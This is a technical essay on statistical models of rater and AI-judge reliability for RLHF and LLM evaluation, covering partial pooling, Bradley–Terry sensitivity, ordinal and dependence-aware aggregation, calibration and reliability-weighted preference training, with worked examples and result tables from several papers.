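Someone can be a careful judge of computer code and a poor judge of medical advice. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes three nested models, in which all raters have the same sensitivity, each rater has one, or each rater has a different one in each context. A hierarchical version of the last model could shrink twice, pulling each rater's sensitivity in a subject towards that rater's average and the average towards the population:

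$$\log\beta_{jc} \sim \text{Normal}(\log\beta_j,\ t)$$

Such a model divides data that are already sparse. A rater with 20 comparisons spread evenly over five subjects has only four per subject. With gaps of 1 and $t = 0.5$, those four comparisons would get a weight of about 16%, so the rater's estimates for the five subjects would barely differ.

Even with more data, the choices cannot show whether raters in general are less sensitive on medical questions than on code. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so every comparison lies within one subject. Doubling everyone's sensitivity on medical questions would therefore have the same effect on the choices as doubling all the medical rewards. The choices can still show that one rater is more sensitive than another on medical questions.

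Separating the two requires outside information. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to estimate whether a cognitive bias probably influenced a label, and adjust that label's $\beta$ during training. They report that this produced a more rational model even from strongly biased data. This replaces an assumption about raters with one about the AI judge, whose errors then affect the sensitivities.

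### BBQ: a test with unreliable raters

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, tested BBQ, a Bayesian version of the coin-flip mixture. BBQ ranks AI systems, so it gives each system one score instead of giving every response a reward. It uses EM to estimate the probability that each choice was informed, along with the systems' scores and the raters' qualities $q_j$. For example, if a rater has $q = 0.8$ and 90% of informed choices are for system A, the probability that the rater's choice was informed is 88% if they chose A and 44% if they chose B.

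Each rater's quality has a fixed Beta(10, 2) prior, with a mean of 0.83. Unlike the prior in a hierarchical model, it is not estimated from the raters' data, and it strongly affects the estimates for raters with few labels. Suppose a rater flips a coin on 33 comparisons that informed raters would get right 90% of the time. If half the choices are right, the most probable quality is 0.55, although the true quality is zero.

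Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that ignores differences between raters. In their main test, which used image-compression systems, raters saw an original image and chose which of two compressed versions looked more like it. Only some of the raters had passed checks of their eyesight and screen. The researchers randomly resampled the raters thousands of times and counted how often each method picked the system that a reference ranking placed first. The table also includes two datasets in which people compared language models.

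| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons per rater | No rater quality | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, unscreened raters | 62 | 33 | 24% | 32% | 61% |
| Images, screened raters | 50 | 40 | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Images, all raters | 112 | 36 | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| HUMAINE (language models) | 1,977 | 53 | 97% | 83% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench (language models) | 65 | 52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

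BBQ's advantage was largest with unscreened raters, but screening raters helped much more than modelling their quality. With screened raters, even the model that ignores rater quality found the best system 99% of the time. On the two language-model datasets, BBQ improved on that model by about one percentage point or not at all. The full rankings also differed little between models. With unscreened raters, the match with the reference order was 0.843 for BBQ, 0.838 for Crowd-BT and 0.837 for the model that ignores rater quality.

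BBQ's gain over the model without rater quality also shrank toward zero as Aczel and colleagues reduced the number of raters or the number of comparisons from each. They explain that the method needs several raters and several comparisons from each to tell good raters from bad ones.

The comparison with Crowd-BT is hard to interpret. BBQ's formula is the same as the original Crowd-BT formula without the reversed raters, so a better description of guessing cannot explain the difference in their results. Aczel and colleagues used the default settings of Google's Crowd-BT implementation, which they describe as simplified. The difference could come from those simplifications, the priors, or how each program fits the model.

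The choice of prior affects the results. When Aczel and colleagues gave the model without rater quality a stronger prior on the systems' scores, its success rate on the images with all raters rose from 77% to at least 99.5%, about the same as BBQ's. Its match with the full reference order fell slightly, from 0.924 to about 0.905. They did not report this check for the unscreened raters alone, so part of BBQ's lead there may also depend on the prior.

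Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck during the research and disclose that the company sells ranking and rater-quality services based on Bradley–Terry models. Mabyduck also paid for the study that produced the image comparisons, on which BBQ had its largest lead.

### Consistent raters with minority values

All these models assume that the responses have one true order, so they treat differences in raters' values as errors. Suppose all raters prefer accurate answers, but most prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones. In half of the comparisons, the responses differ only in accuracy, and in the other half only in length. Each rater follows their own preference 88% of the time.

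A minority rater agrees with the majority on 88% of the accuracy comparisons and 12% of the length comparisons, or 50% overall. If the model uses the majority's preferences as the shared reward, the best estimate of this rater's $\beta$ is zero, the same as for someone who flips a coin. Allowing negative values would not change this estimate, because the rater's agreement on accuracy cancels their disagreement on length.

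The estimate also changes the reward. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap between long and short answers is 0.63, because 65% of all choices favour the longer answer. Once the model has a sensitivity for each rater, the minority's sensitivity falls to zero and the gap rises to 2, which matches the majority's preference. The shared reward, previously a compromise between the two groups, now represents only the majority. Training methods that give less weight to raters with low $\beta$ would have the same effect.

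Raters who oppose the majority on everything are easier to describe, but a model that requires $\beta$ to be positive still cannot represent them. The table uses comparisons with a gap of 1 and the same population as before, where $\log\beta$ has mean 0 and spread 0.5.

| Choices that match the shared reward | Most probable $\beta$ | Agreement that this $\beta$ implies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 1.05 | 74% |
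| 10 of 20 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 4 of 20 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 50 of 100 | 0.39 | 60% |
| 20 of 100 | 0.19 | 55% |

In the model's estimates, a rater who disagrees with the shared reward in 16 of 20 comparisons looks almost the same as one who guesses at random in 100. Shrinkage moves the first rater's estimate further from their actual behaviour, so the model predicts 60% agreement for someone who agreed 20% of the time.

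If the population distribution instead allows negative values, for example a normal distribution of $\beta$ around 1 with the same spread, a record of 20 out of 100 gives a sensitivity of −0.95, and the opposition is visible. A record of 4 out of 20 gives only −0.22, so a firm opponent with few comparisons still looks close to guessing. Raj found just one slightly negative slope among the 1,394 raters in PRISM, but this is weak evidence that opposed raters are rare, because the method pulled every slope towards a positive average.

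A negative ability estimate creates a different problem for a rater with minority values. The model counts that rater's choices in reverse, so each vote for a short answer becomes evidence that the long one is better. Jin et al. and Chen et al. designed this feature to recover information from adversaries. *am-ELO* (2025), which adds rater ability to rankings of chatbots, flags raters with negative ability as anomalous and suggests that they may label inconsistently or arbitrarily. But arbitrary labels give an ability close to zero, while a clearly negative estimate requires consistent disagreement, which could come from malice, misread instructions or different values.

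Repeated comparisons can help separate values from noise. The minority rater in the example above would choose the same response twice in 79% of repeated pairs, and a coin-flipper in 50%, although both have an estimated $\beta$ of zero. But repetition cannot show why a consistent rater disagrees. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may answer the same way every time while judging something the developer did not intend. The researchers recommend fixing the instructions in that case, and representing separate preferences only where people understand the question the same way and still disagree.

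### One shared target or separate preferences

Two 2026 papers, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe each rater as having a separate reward function. Standard training then fits a single reward function to all the raters. Whether the differences between raters' functions are errors depends on what the developer wants to measure.

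*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may apply the developers' standards to more cases than the developers could judge themselves. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

A model that assumes a shared target suits raters who apply a company's policy or judge factual accuracy, because they can be wrong and disagreement is a reasonable sign of error. The same model is inappropriate when raters are a sample of public opinion, because their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure. In that case, Coyne suggests training on the share of raters who chose each answer instead of on a single verdict. When raters have authority, agreement with the others does not measure quality, and combining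 their votes becomes a question of fairness.

Using one target also has a practical advantage, because estimating separate preferences requires far more data. Giving each of PRISM's 1,500 raters one sensitivity adds 1,500 parameters to the reward model, while giving each rater a separate set of 4,096 weights would add about 6.1 million. Half of those raters gave 19 labels or fewer. Some raters may also have no stable preference to learn, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for one before they personalise a reward model.

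Partial pooling offers a compromise, because it can apply to the weights of the reward function as well as to sensitivity:

$$\mathbf{w}_j \sim \text{Normal}(\bar{\mathbf{w}},\ \Sigma)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds rater $j$'s weights for features such as accuracy and length, $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the population average, and $\Sigma$ describes how the weights vary between raters. A rater who has often chosen short answers can have a negative weight on length. The model could use a few broad features to limit the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues describe another option, which predicts a rater's weights from background information through a low-rank matrix.

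The hierarchical model still pulls estimates for minority raters towards the majority. If 70% of raters have a length weight of 2 and 30% have a weight of −2, the average is 0.8, and a minority rater with a short record would get a positive estimate. A model with two groups of raters would fit better, as it would for a workforce that mixes careful raters with guessers.

Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the right role for raters in each one. A developer could ask which response is more accurate and, separately, which one the rater prefers. In the example above, a sensitivity estimated only from the accuracy comparisons would be 1 for both groups, so the model would no longer count the minority's taste as carelessness. The developer would still have to assume that people who judge accuracy carefully are equally careful when stating a preference.

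## AI judges as raters

With human raters, the main difficulty is that each person gives few labels. A panel of AI judges has few raters but a great many labels from each, because a developer can afford to have every judge label every item. In one dataset in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, six judges each labelled 20,000 items, and in another, 17 judges each labelled about 28,000. The human raters in MultiPref gave an average of 184 labels each.

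### Few judges, many labels

If the correct answers are known, 20,000 labels from one judge estimate an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. In a population with a mean of 75% and $\kappa = 20$, the judge's own record gets a weight of 99.9%, so shrinkage from pooling across judges moves the estimate by less than a hundredth of a point. The population, however, is poorly measured when there are few judges. Even if the accuracies of six judges were known exactly, the estimated variance across judges would have a relative standard error of 63%.

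Human raters cannot stand in for the missing population of AI judges, because AI judges differ from them systematically. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine AI judges a ten-question survey about hate speech that 11,143 people had already used. They fitted a Rasch model, which explains each answer by the hatefulness of the comment, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the rater, meaning how much convincing the rater needs before calling a comment hateful. The judges ranked the comments much as people did (correlation 0.92), but applied a much higher threshold on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Across 33 AI models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52), so capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity. A statistical model for a mixed panel should therefore include whether each rater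 is a person or an AI system, and perhaps how capable the system is.

Pooling can help more across one judge's tasks than across different judges. Suppose a judge answers 25 check questions in each of many tasks, and its accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points between tasks, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 63. Each task's own record gets a weight of 25/(25 + 63), or 28%, so a score of 15 out of 25 gives an estimate of 74% instead of 60%. Pooling cuts the typical error from 8 points to 4.2, although assuming 80% for every task would cut it to 5. A developer can also add tasks and prompt wordings until the spread between them is well measured, whereas the supply of unrelated AI judges is limited.

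*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* pools across judging conditions in this way. On two of its benchmarks, each judge saw every item under six conditions, which combined two answer orders with three versions of the instructions. The model describes the probability $p_{ijc}$ that judge $j$ gives to answer A on item $i$ under condition $c$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j u_i + b_j + d_c + h_{jc} + \text{error}$$

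Here $u_i$ is the panel's shared preference on item $i$, $a_j$ is judge $j$'s sensitivity to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards A. Condition $c$ shifts all judges by $d_c$ and judge $j$ by a further $h_{jc}$. A penalty pulls $h_{jc}$ towards zero, which moves the estimate of a judge's reaction to stricter instructions towards the panel's common reaction. The analyst sets the strength of the penalty, whereas a hierarchical model would estimate it from how much the judges' reactions differ.

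*Skewed Score* (2025) presents a Bayesian framework for AI graders, with software in the open-source HiBayes package. A single regression models both the evaluated systems and the graders, so it can separate a system's performance from biases such as a grader's preference for its own answers or for long ones. The hierarchical versions pool information across graders and items, which also helps estimate a group's average bias. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without measuring any real grader.

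The number of graders limits what we can learn from a hierarchical model about graders in general. If self-preference varies between graders with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over six graders has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, no matter how many answers each grader scores.

### Sharing evidence across rating dimensions

Each judge provides fewer labels when the benchmark is small. Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, has 360 items, and SummEval, a set of news summaries, has 1,600. Judges rate each item on several dimensions, such as coherence and relevance, often on a five-point scale. With five points, a Dawid–Skene model has to estimate 20 numbers per judge for each dimension.

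*AGORA* needs only five, because its model uses the order of the scale. Each item has a continuous quality $u_i$ on a given dimension, and the probability that judge $j$ gives a rating of at least $k$ is

$$P(y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j u_i - t_{jk})}}$$

The four thresholds $t_{jk}$ rise with $k$ and are low for a lenient judge. The discrimination $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality. A judge with $\alpha = 2$ and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 gives a 4 or a 5 to 27% of average items and to 73% of items one standard deviation better. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and the same thresholds, the share would rise only from 27% to 31%. A judge's weight in the final score depends on the square of $\alpha$, so a judge with half the discrimination counts roughly a quarter as much.

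The thresholds in this model are always in order, so we cannot tell from the fitted values whether a judge misuses the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol found such misuse with a model that lets thresholds fall out of order. On the question about violence, the AI judges agreed well, but the threshold for a stronger answer was sometimes lower than the threshold for a milder one.

AGORA also estimates how the dimensions correlate across items. If coherence and relevance correlate at 0.6, a summary one standard deviation above average in coherence has an expected relevance 0.6 standard deviations above average before any judge has rated its relevance. The model thus shares information about items across dimensions, but each judge has a separate discrimination and separate thresholds for each dimension.

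AGORA does not learn a population distribution over judges. Instead, a penalty pulls each judge's discrimination towards zero, mainly to keep the estimate finite when a judge's ratings follow quality almost perfectly. A judge with few ratings is therefore pulled towards one whose ratings carry no information about quality, whereas a hierarchical model would pull it towards the average judge.

Estimating the judges' parameters introduces errors of its own, which a plain mean of their ratings avoids. If AGORA's estimation errors cost it $C/N$ in accuracy with $N$ items, and equal weighting costs the mean $\Delta$ whatever the number of items, then AGORA is expected to do better above a break-even number of items:

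$$N_c = \frac{C}{\Delta}$$

Accuracy here is the squared correlation between the scores and the true qualities. When the judges are fairly similar, $\Delta$ grows with the square of the differences in their reliability. Suppose five judges' ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best possible accuracy is 0.793 and the mean's accuracy is 0.744, so the break-even point is about 27 items. If the judges differed half as much, the break-even point would be about 110 items. In simulations of the five judges, AGORA did better than the mean in 47% of datasets with 25 items and in 96% of those with 100.

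The ordinal model's advantage over Dawid–Skene depends on the number of rating categories. When true quality takes one of $K$ levels, so that both models are correct, Dawid–Skene needs about 3.6 times as many items as the ordinal model for the same accuracy with three categories, and 12 times as many with five. With two categories, such as harmful and harmless, the models are equally efficient.

The paper tests AGORA on SummEval, Topical-Chat and WMT22, which has 19,725 translated segments. It draws 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and correlates each method's scores with human ratings, using either 50 items or all of them.

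| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Mean without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA, dimensions separate | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
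| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks, as expected given its many parameters. With all the items, it beat the mean and came within 0.012 of AGORA. A simpler method, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others, achieved much of AGORA's gain over the mean and did almost as well as AGORA with separate dimensions.

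Sharing across dimensions added 0.004 to 0.011 on SummEval and Topical-Chat. (WMT22 has only one dimension.) The gain did not disappear with more items, probably because each item's quality is still estimated from only five ratings per dimension, however many items there are.

One judge in the pool, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432 by itself on the full benchmarks, close to the average AGORA panel on two of them. A developer without human ratings would not have known to choose it.

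### Reliability in AI judges' comparisons

The sensitivity model for preference comparisons also works for AI judges. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called BT-σ, which divides the gap in reward by a number $\sigma_j$ for each judge, so $1/\sigma_j$ is the sensitivity $\beta_j$. BT-σ uses the probability that a judge assigns to each answer, averaged over both orders of presentation, whereas models for human raters use only the choice. It estimates the rewards and the $\sigma_j$ together by maximum likelihood, without a population model or human labels.

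Eight open-weight language models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, compared every pair of summaries among the 16 that SummEval has for each of 100 articles. The table gives the correlation with human rankings, averaged over four dimensions.

| Method | SummEval |
|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges alike | 0.494 |
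| Bradley–Terry, each judge rescaled with human labels | 0.502 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a single ranking to all the comparisons. Modelling the judges added 0.011, and 0.013 on Topical-Chat. Gemma 2 9B by itself reached 0.504 on SummEval, so the whole panel with BT-σ only matched its best member.

A judge's $1/\sigma_j$ measures consistency better than correctness. On SummEval, it correlated at 0.72 with agreement with human rankings and at 0.90 with freedom from cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a majority of consistent judges who share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, can pass that bias on to the ranking. The estimate also depends on how confident the judges are. Suppose two judges always prefer the better of two responses, but one gives it a probability of 99% and the other 60%. Their log-odds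 are 4.6 and 0.41, so the first judge's estimated sensitivity is 11 times as high, although both are always right.

Papers disagree on whether a judge's reliability varies between dimensions. *AGORA* cites evidence that the best judge on one dimension can be among the worst on another. When Qian and colleagues gave each judge a separate $\sigma$ for every dimension, the correlation rose only from 0.505 to 0.506 on SummEval and from 0.598 to 0.600 on Topical-Chat, and they concluded that one $\sigma$ per judge is usually enough. A hierarchical model could estimate how much a judge's reliability varies around its average across dimensions, but neither paper fits one. Doing so would make little difference on the full SummEval, where each judge made 24,000 comparisons per dimension, but it could matter with 50 items.

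The pairwise version of AGORA, whose prior pulls each judge's sensitivity towards zero, did better by 0.001 to 0.014 than a model whose fixed prior pulls it towards a typical value. The gain may not come from the difference in priors, because the two models can also differ in how they treat ties.

### Two judges that share their errors

AGORA and BT-σ both assume that judges err independently once an item's quality is fixed. AI judges often violate this assumption because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

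Consider three judges that are each right 80% of the time on two equally common classes. Judges A and B always give the same answer, and judge C errs independently of them. A and B agree on every item, and each agrees with C on 68%, so the rescaled agreements are 1, 0.36 and 0.36. The three-rater formula then gives

$$a_A^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.36}{0.36} = 1 \qquad\qquad a_C^2 = \frac{0.36 \times 0.36}{1} = 0.13$$

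These values correspond to accuracies of 100% for A and B and 68% for C. The model treats A and B's shared answer as the truth and every disagreement as C's mistake, although all three are equally accurate.

Shrinkage does not fix this. Complete pooling, its strongest form, fits one accuracy to all three judges, and 88% best explains their agreement. Partial pooling gives estimates between the unpooled values and 88%, so A and B stay above 88%, and C's estimate is right only if the amount of pooling happens to be right for C. The table shows how probable each set of estimates makes the pair's answer.

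| Votes | Share of items | Real probability that the pair is right | No pooling | Complete pooling | True accuracies, errors treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 68% | 94% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 32% | 50% | 100% | 88% | 80% |

Shrinkage reduces the random error that comes from having few labels, but the error here comes from assuming independence, so more items would not reduce it. Shrinking toward the population mean does not correct it either, because the model calculates that mean from the same inflated agreement. As the last column shows, even the true accuracies give the wrong probabilities, because the model treats A's and B's mistakes as independent when they occur on the same items.

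If a model allows for shared errors, however, the votes do not determine the judges' accuracies. The same votes fit equally well with a pair and a judge C that are all 80% accurate, a perfect pair and a 68% accurate judge C, or a 68% accurate pair and a perfect judge C. Check questions can separate these cases quickly, since the pair's first wrong answer rules out a perfect pair.

In *AGORA*, between 39 and 46 of the 100 panels on each benchmark contained two judges from the same model family, and the method did better than the plain mean in 96% of those panels. But the mean also counts a duplicated opinion twice, so this result does not show how much the shared errors reduced accuracy.

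### Modelling the dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges. Let $v_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes "harmful" and 0 otherwise. For an item whose true label is $y$, the probability of a set of votes is

$$P(v \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} v_j v_k\Big)$$

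The number $h_j^{(y)}$ controls how readily judge $j$ votes "harmful". A positive $W_{jk}^{(y)}$ means that judges $j$ and $k$ vote "harmful" together more often than independent judges would. If the $W$ values are the same for both true labels, the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for duplicated opinions. If they differ, which judges agree is also evidence about the label.

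With six judges, this model has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for Dawid–Skene. Six yes-or-no votes can form 64 patterns, which give 63 independent frequencies. Three judges give only seven, too few to estimate the 13 parameters this model would then have.

The test of the model used six AI judges, including two Claude models and two Llama 4 models. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was factually correct. The statistical models learned from up to 2,500 unlabelled items for the question task, 3,000 for toxicity and 1,000 for summaries. The table gives accuracy on held-out items, averaged over 20 random splits.

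| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independent errors | Dependence, same for both labels | Dependence, different for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Weighting the judges by estimated reliability improved on the majority vote by one to three points, and modelling the dependence between judges added another seven or eight. For these panels, accounting for which judges err together mattered more than accounting for how accurate each one is. The gains could be smaller on ordinary data, because the toxicity set deliberately over-represents comments that people disagreed on and half of the summaries come from a set with planted errors.

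Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not help a method that assumes independent errors. Suppose that on harmless messages 60% of judges vote "harmless", each deciding independently. On nine in ten harmful messages 90% of judges vote "harmful", but on the rest they make a shared error and 90% vote "harmless". Every judge is better than chance on both kinds of message. Such a method mislabels the messages with the shared error, and a larger panel increases its confidence in the wrong label. A model of the dependence can label these messages "harmful" because harmless messages get only about 60% "harmless" votes. If they also got 90%, the votes could not reveal the shared error.

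The paper also constructs a three-judge panel for which a model that uses the judges' true error rates, but assumes their errors are independent, can choose the less likely label. For one set of votes, the true probability of class 1 is 4%, but the model puts it at 97%. Two of the three judges usually vote for the wrong class, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible but not that it is likely in a real panel.

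Changing the judging conditions can expose some shared errors without a model of how the judges' errors depend on each other. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* gives each panel verdict a risk score that combines the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between individual judges and the rest of the panel, and, where the data allow, the effect of changing the answer order or the instructions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores had an error rate of 14.7%, compared with 17.4% for the best competing score. The risk score was also better than its competitors at finding wrong verdicts among items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, all the judges chose A, but the human choice was B. The score flagged this verdict because the judges' preferences changed sharply when the answer order was reversed. Changing the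 order or wording would not expose a shared error that depends on neither.

### Calibrating weak judges or discarding them

A developer who has known answers can use them to correct a panel's probabilities directly. In the three-judge example, a calibration step would map a stated probability of 80% to 50% and one of 98.5% to 94%, without modeling why the stated probabilities are too high.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) asked whether a developer with some known answers should calibrate the whole panel or keep only the most accurate judges. Li estimated each judge's accuracy from a uniform prior, with no pooling across judges, and added up the judges' weighted votes as if their errors were independent. Li could use half of each benchmark for fitting and tested on the other half. The table gives the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct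 answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69.

| Benchmark | Judges | All judges, uncalibrated | Best five, uncalibrated | All judges, calibrated | Best five, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 1.218 | 0.583 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.411 | 0.214 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 1.454 | 0.679 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Before calibration, the full panel had a higher loss than a constant prediction of 50% on two of the three benchmarks. On JudgeBench it was right on 74% of pairs, so its high loss there comes from overconfidence, as one would expect when a model treats the shared opinions of dozens of judges as separate evidence. Keeping only the best three judges raised accuracy on JudgeBench to 80%.

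After calibration, the full panel had a lower loss than the best five judges. The same was true on LLMBar, a fourth benchmark with 53 judges, where the losses were 0.012 for the full panel and 0.014 for the best five, though the best ten did about as well as the full panel. Part of the argument for keeping weak judges is that an analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the answers of a judge who is usually wrong. Extra votes also cannot worsen an ideal forecast, because the forecaster can ignore them, but they can worsen a forecast based on estimated error rates.

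The calibrated losses are hard to believe. A loss of 0.016 means the correct answer typically received a probability of 98%, yet the same panel was right on only 74% of pairs before calibration. Even a plain majority vote, right on 70% of JudgeBench, had a calibrated loss of 0.023. Rescaling a score would not normally turn so many wrong verdicts into nearly certain right ones. It could do so if almost all the correct answers carried the same label, because the calibration step could then learn to predict that label and give the judges' verdicts little weight. Repeating the comparison with the answers in random order, so that both labels are equally common, would test this explanation.

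## Using the estimates in training

A rater model gives a probability for each possible label of an item and a range of plausible accuracies for each rater. Developers can train on the label probabilities and use the accuracy ranges to help decide which raters to keep and which to ask for more labels.

### One comparison, three raters

Three raters compare responses A and B. Rater 1, who got 170 of 200 check questions right, prefers A. Raters 2 and 3, who each got 3 of 5 right, prefer B. With a population mean of 75% and $\kappa = 20$, partial pooling gives estimated accuracies of 84%, 72% and 72%. The table shows each vote weighted by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy.

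| Method | Weight of rater 1 (A) | Weight of raters 2 and 3 (B) | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 each | Treated as certain |
| Complete pooling, everyone 75% accurate | 1.10 | 1.10 each | 75% |
| Raw scores | 1.73 | 0.41 each | 28% |
| Partial pooling | 1.67 | 0.94 each | 56% |

Weighting raters by their raw scores reverses the majority because it treats five answers as firm evidence that raters 2 and 3 are little better than guessing. Partial pooling still favours B, but only slightly. If rater 2 had answered all five questions correctly, their raw score of 100% would give them infinite weight and make B certain. With partial pooling, their estimated accuracy would be 80% and the probability of B would be 66%.

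A developer can use this probability in training as a soft target. If $q$ is the probability that A is better and $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ is the gap in reward, the loss is

$$-q\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - (1-q)\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

The loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a probability of $q$. Here $q$ is 44%, so the model should score B 0.22 higher than A. If the label were just "B", the loss would keep falling as B's lead over A grew.

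The developer could instead keep the single label and multiply its loss by a weight. A low weight makes the comparison count less than others, but the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows. A model large enough to memorise its training data can therefore learn a wrong label despite the low weight.

A corrected loss suits items with one label. If the rater errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the developer replaces the loss $L$ with

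$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the rater's errors. But the division magnifies the labels of weak raters and is very sensitive to $\varepsilon$. A rater who gets 2 of 5 check questions right has a raw error rate of 60%, so the denominator is −0.2 and the correction treats the label as evidence for the opposite answer. The pooled error rate is 32%, which gives a denominator of 0.36 and leaves the label's direction unchanged.

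### Probabilities or single labels

*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* includes a simulation of training on label probabilities. Han and colleagues generated 1,024 items with 32 correlated features and used known coefficients to calculate each item's probability of belonging to one of two classes. They tried to recover the coefficients in five ways, over 32 trials.

A linear regression on the log-odds had the smallest error, and adding noise to the log-odds made it only slightly worse. A logistic regression weighted by the probabilities, which is the same as using soft targets, had the next smallest error. Drawing a random label from each item's probability did worse, and taking the most probable label did worst. The most probable label is the same whether its probability is 51% or 99%, so using it discards most of the information about the size of the coefficients.

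The simulation contains no raters, and the regressions received exact probabilities. With exact probabilities, both soft targets and log-odds would recover the coefficients perfectly if the analysis did not also shrink the coefficients towards zero. Real rater models make mistakes, and log-odds are more sensitive to overconfidence. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.99% barely changes a soft target but doubles the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2. Soft targets are therefore safer for a panel of AI judges that share errors.

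### RGPO

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a rater model by measuring the quality of the language models trained with it. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), fits an ordinary Dawid–Skene model by EM, without pooling. Each rater can prefer A, prefer B or declare a tie, so the confusion matrices have three rows. RGPO gives each comparison its most probable label and drops those it labels as ties.

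It then weights the remaining comparisons by how far the raters agree. A rater's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in the confusion matrix. Leaving out votes for a tie, let $P_i$ be the share of the total score that belongs to raters who preferred A. The weight is

$$s_i = 1 + P_i\log_2 P_i + (1-P_i)\log_2(1-P_i) \qquad\qquad \tilde s_i = \tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(s_i/\lambda)\right]$$

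The agreement $s_i$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. Training multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by a weight $\tilde s_i$, which ranges only from 0.50 to 0.88 with the default $\lambda = 1$.

The weight depends only loosely on reliability. A rater who guesses at random among three labels scores 0.33, about half the MultiPref average of 0.65, so they still get about half an average rater's vote. A unanimous comparison gets the highest weight even if all its raters are unreliable.

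Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and to two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and compared each with training on unweighted votes. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model on 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard does the same on 500 difficult requests. The table gives win rates in per cent without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval rates are adjusted for answer length.

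| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
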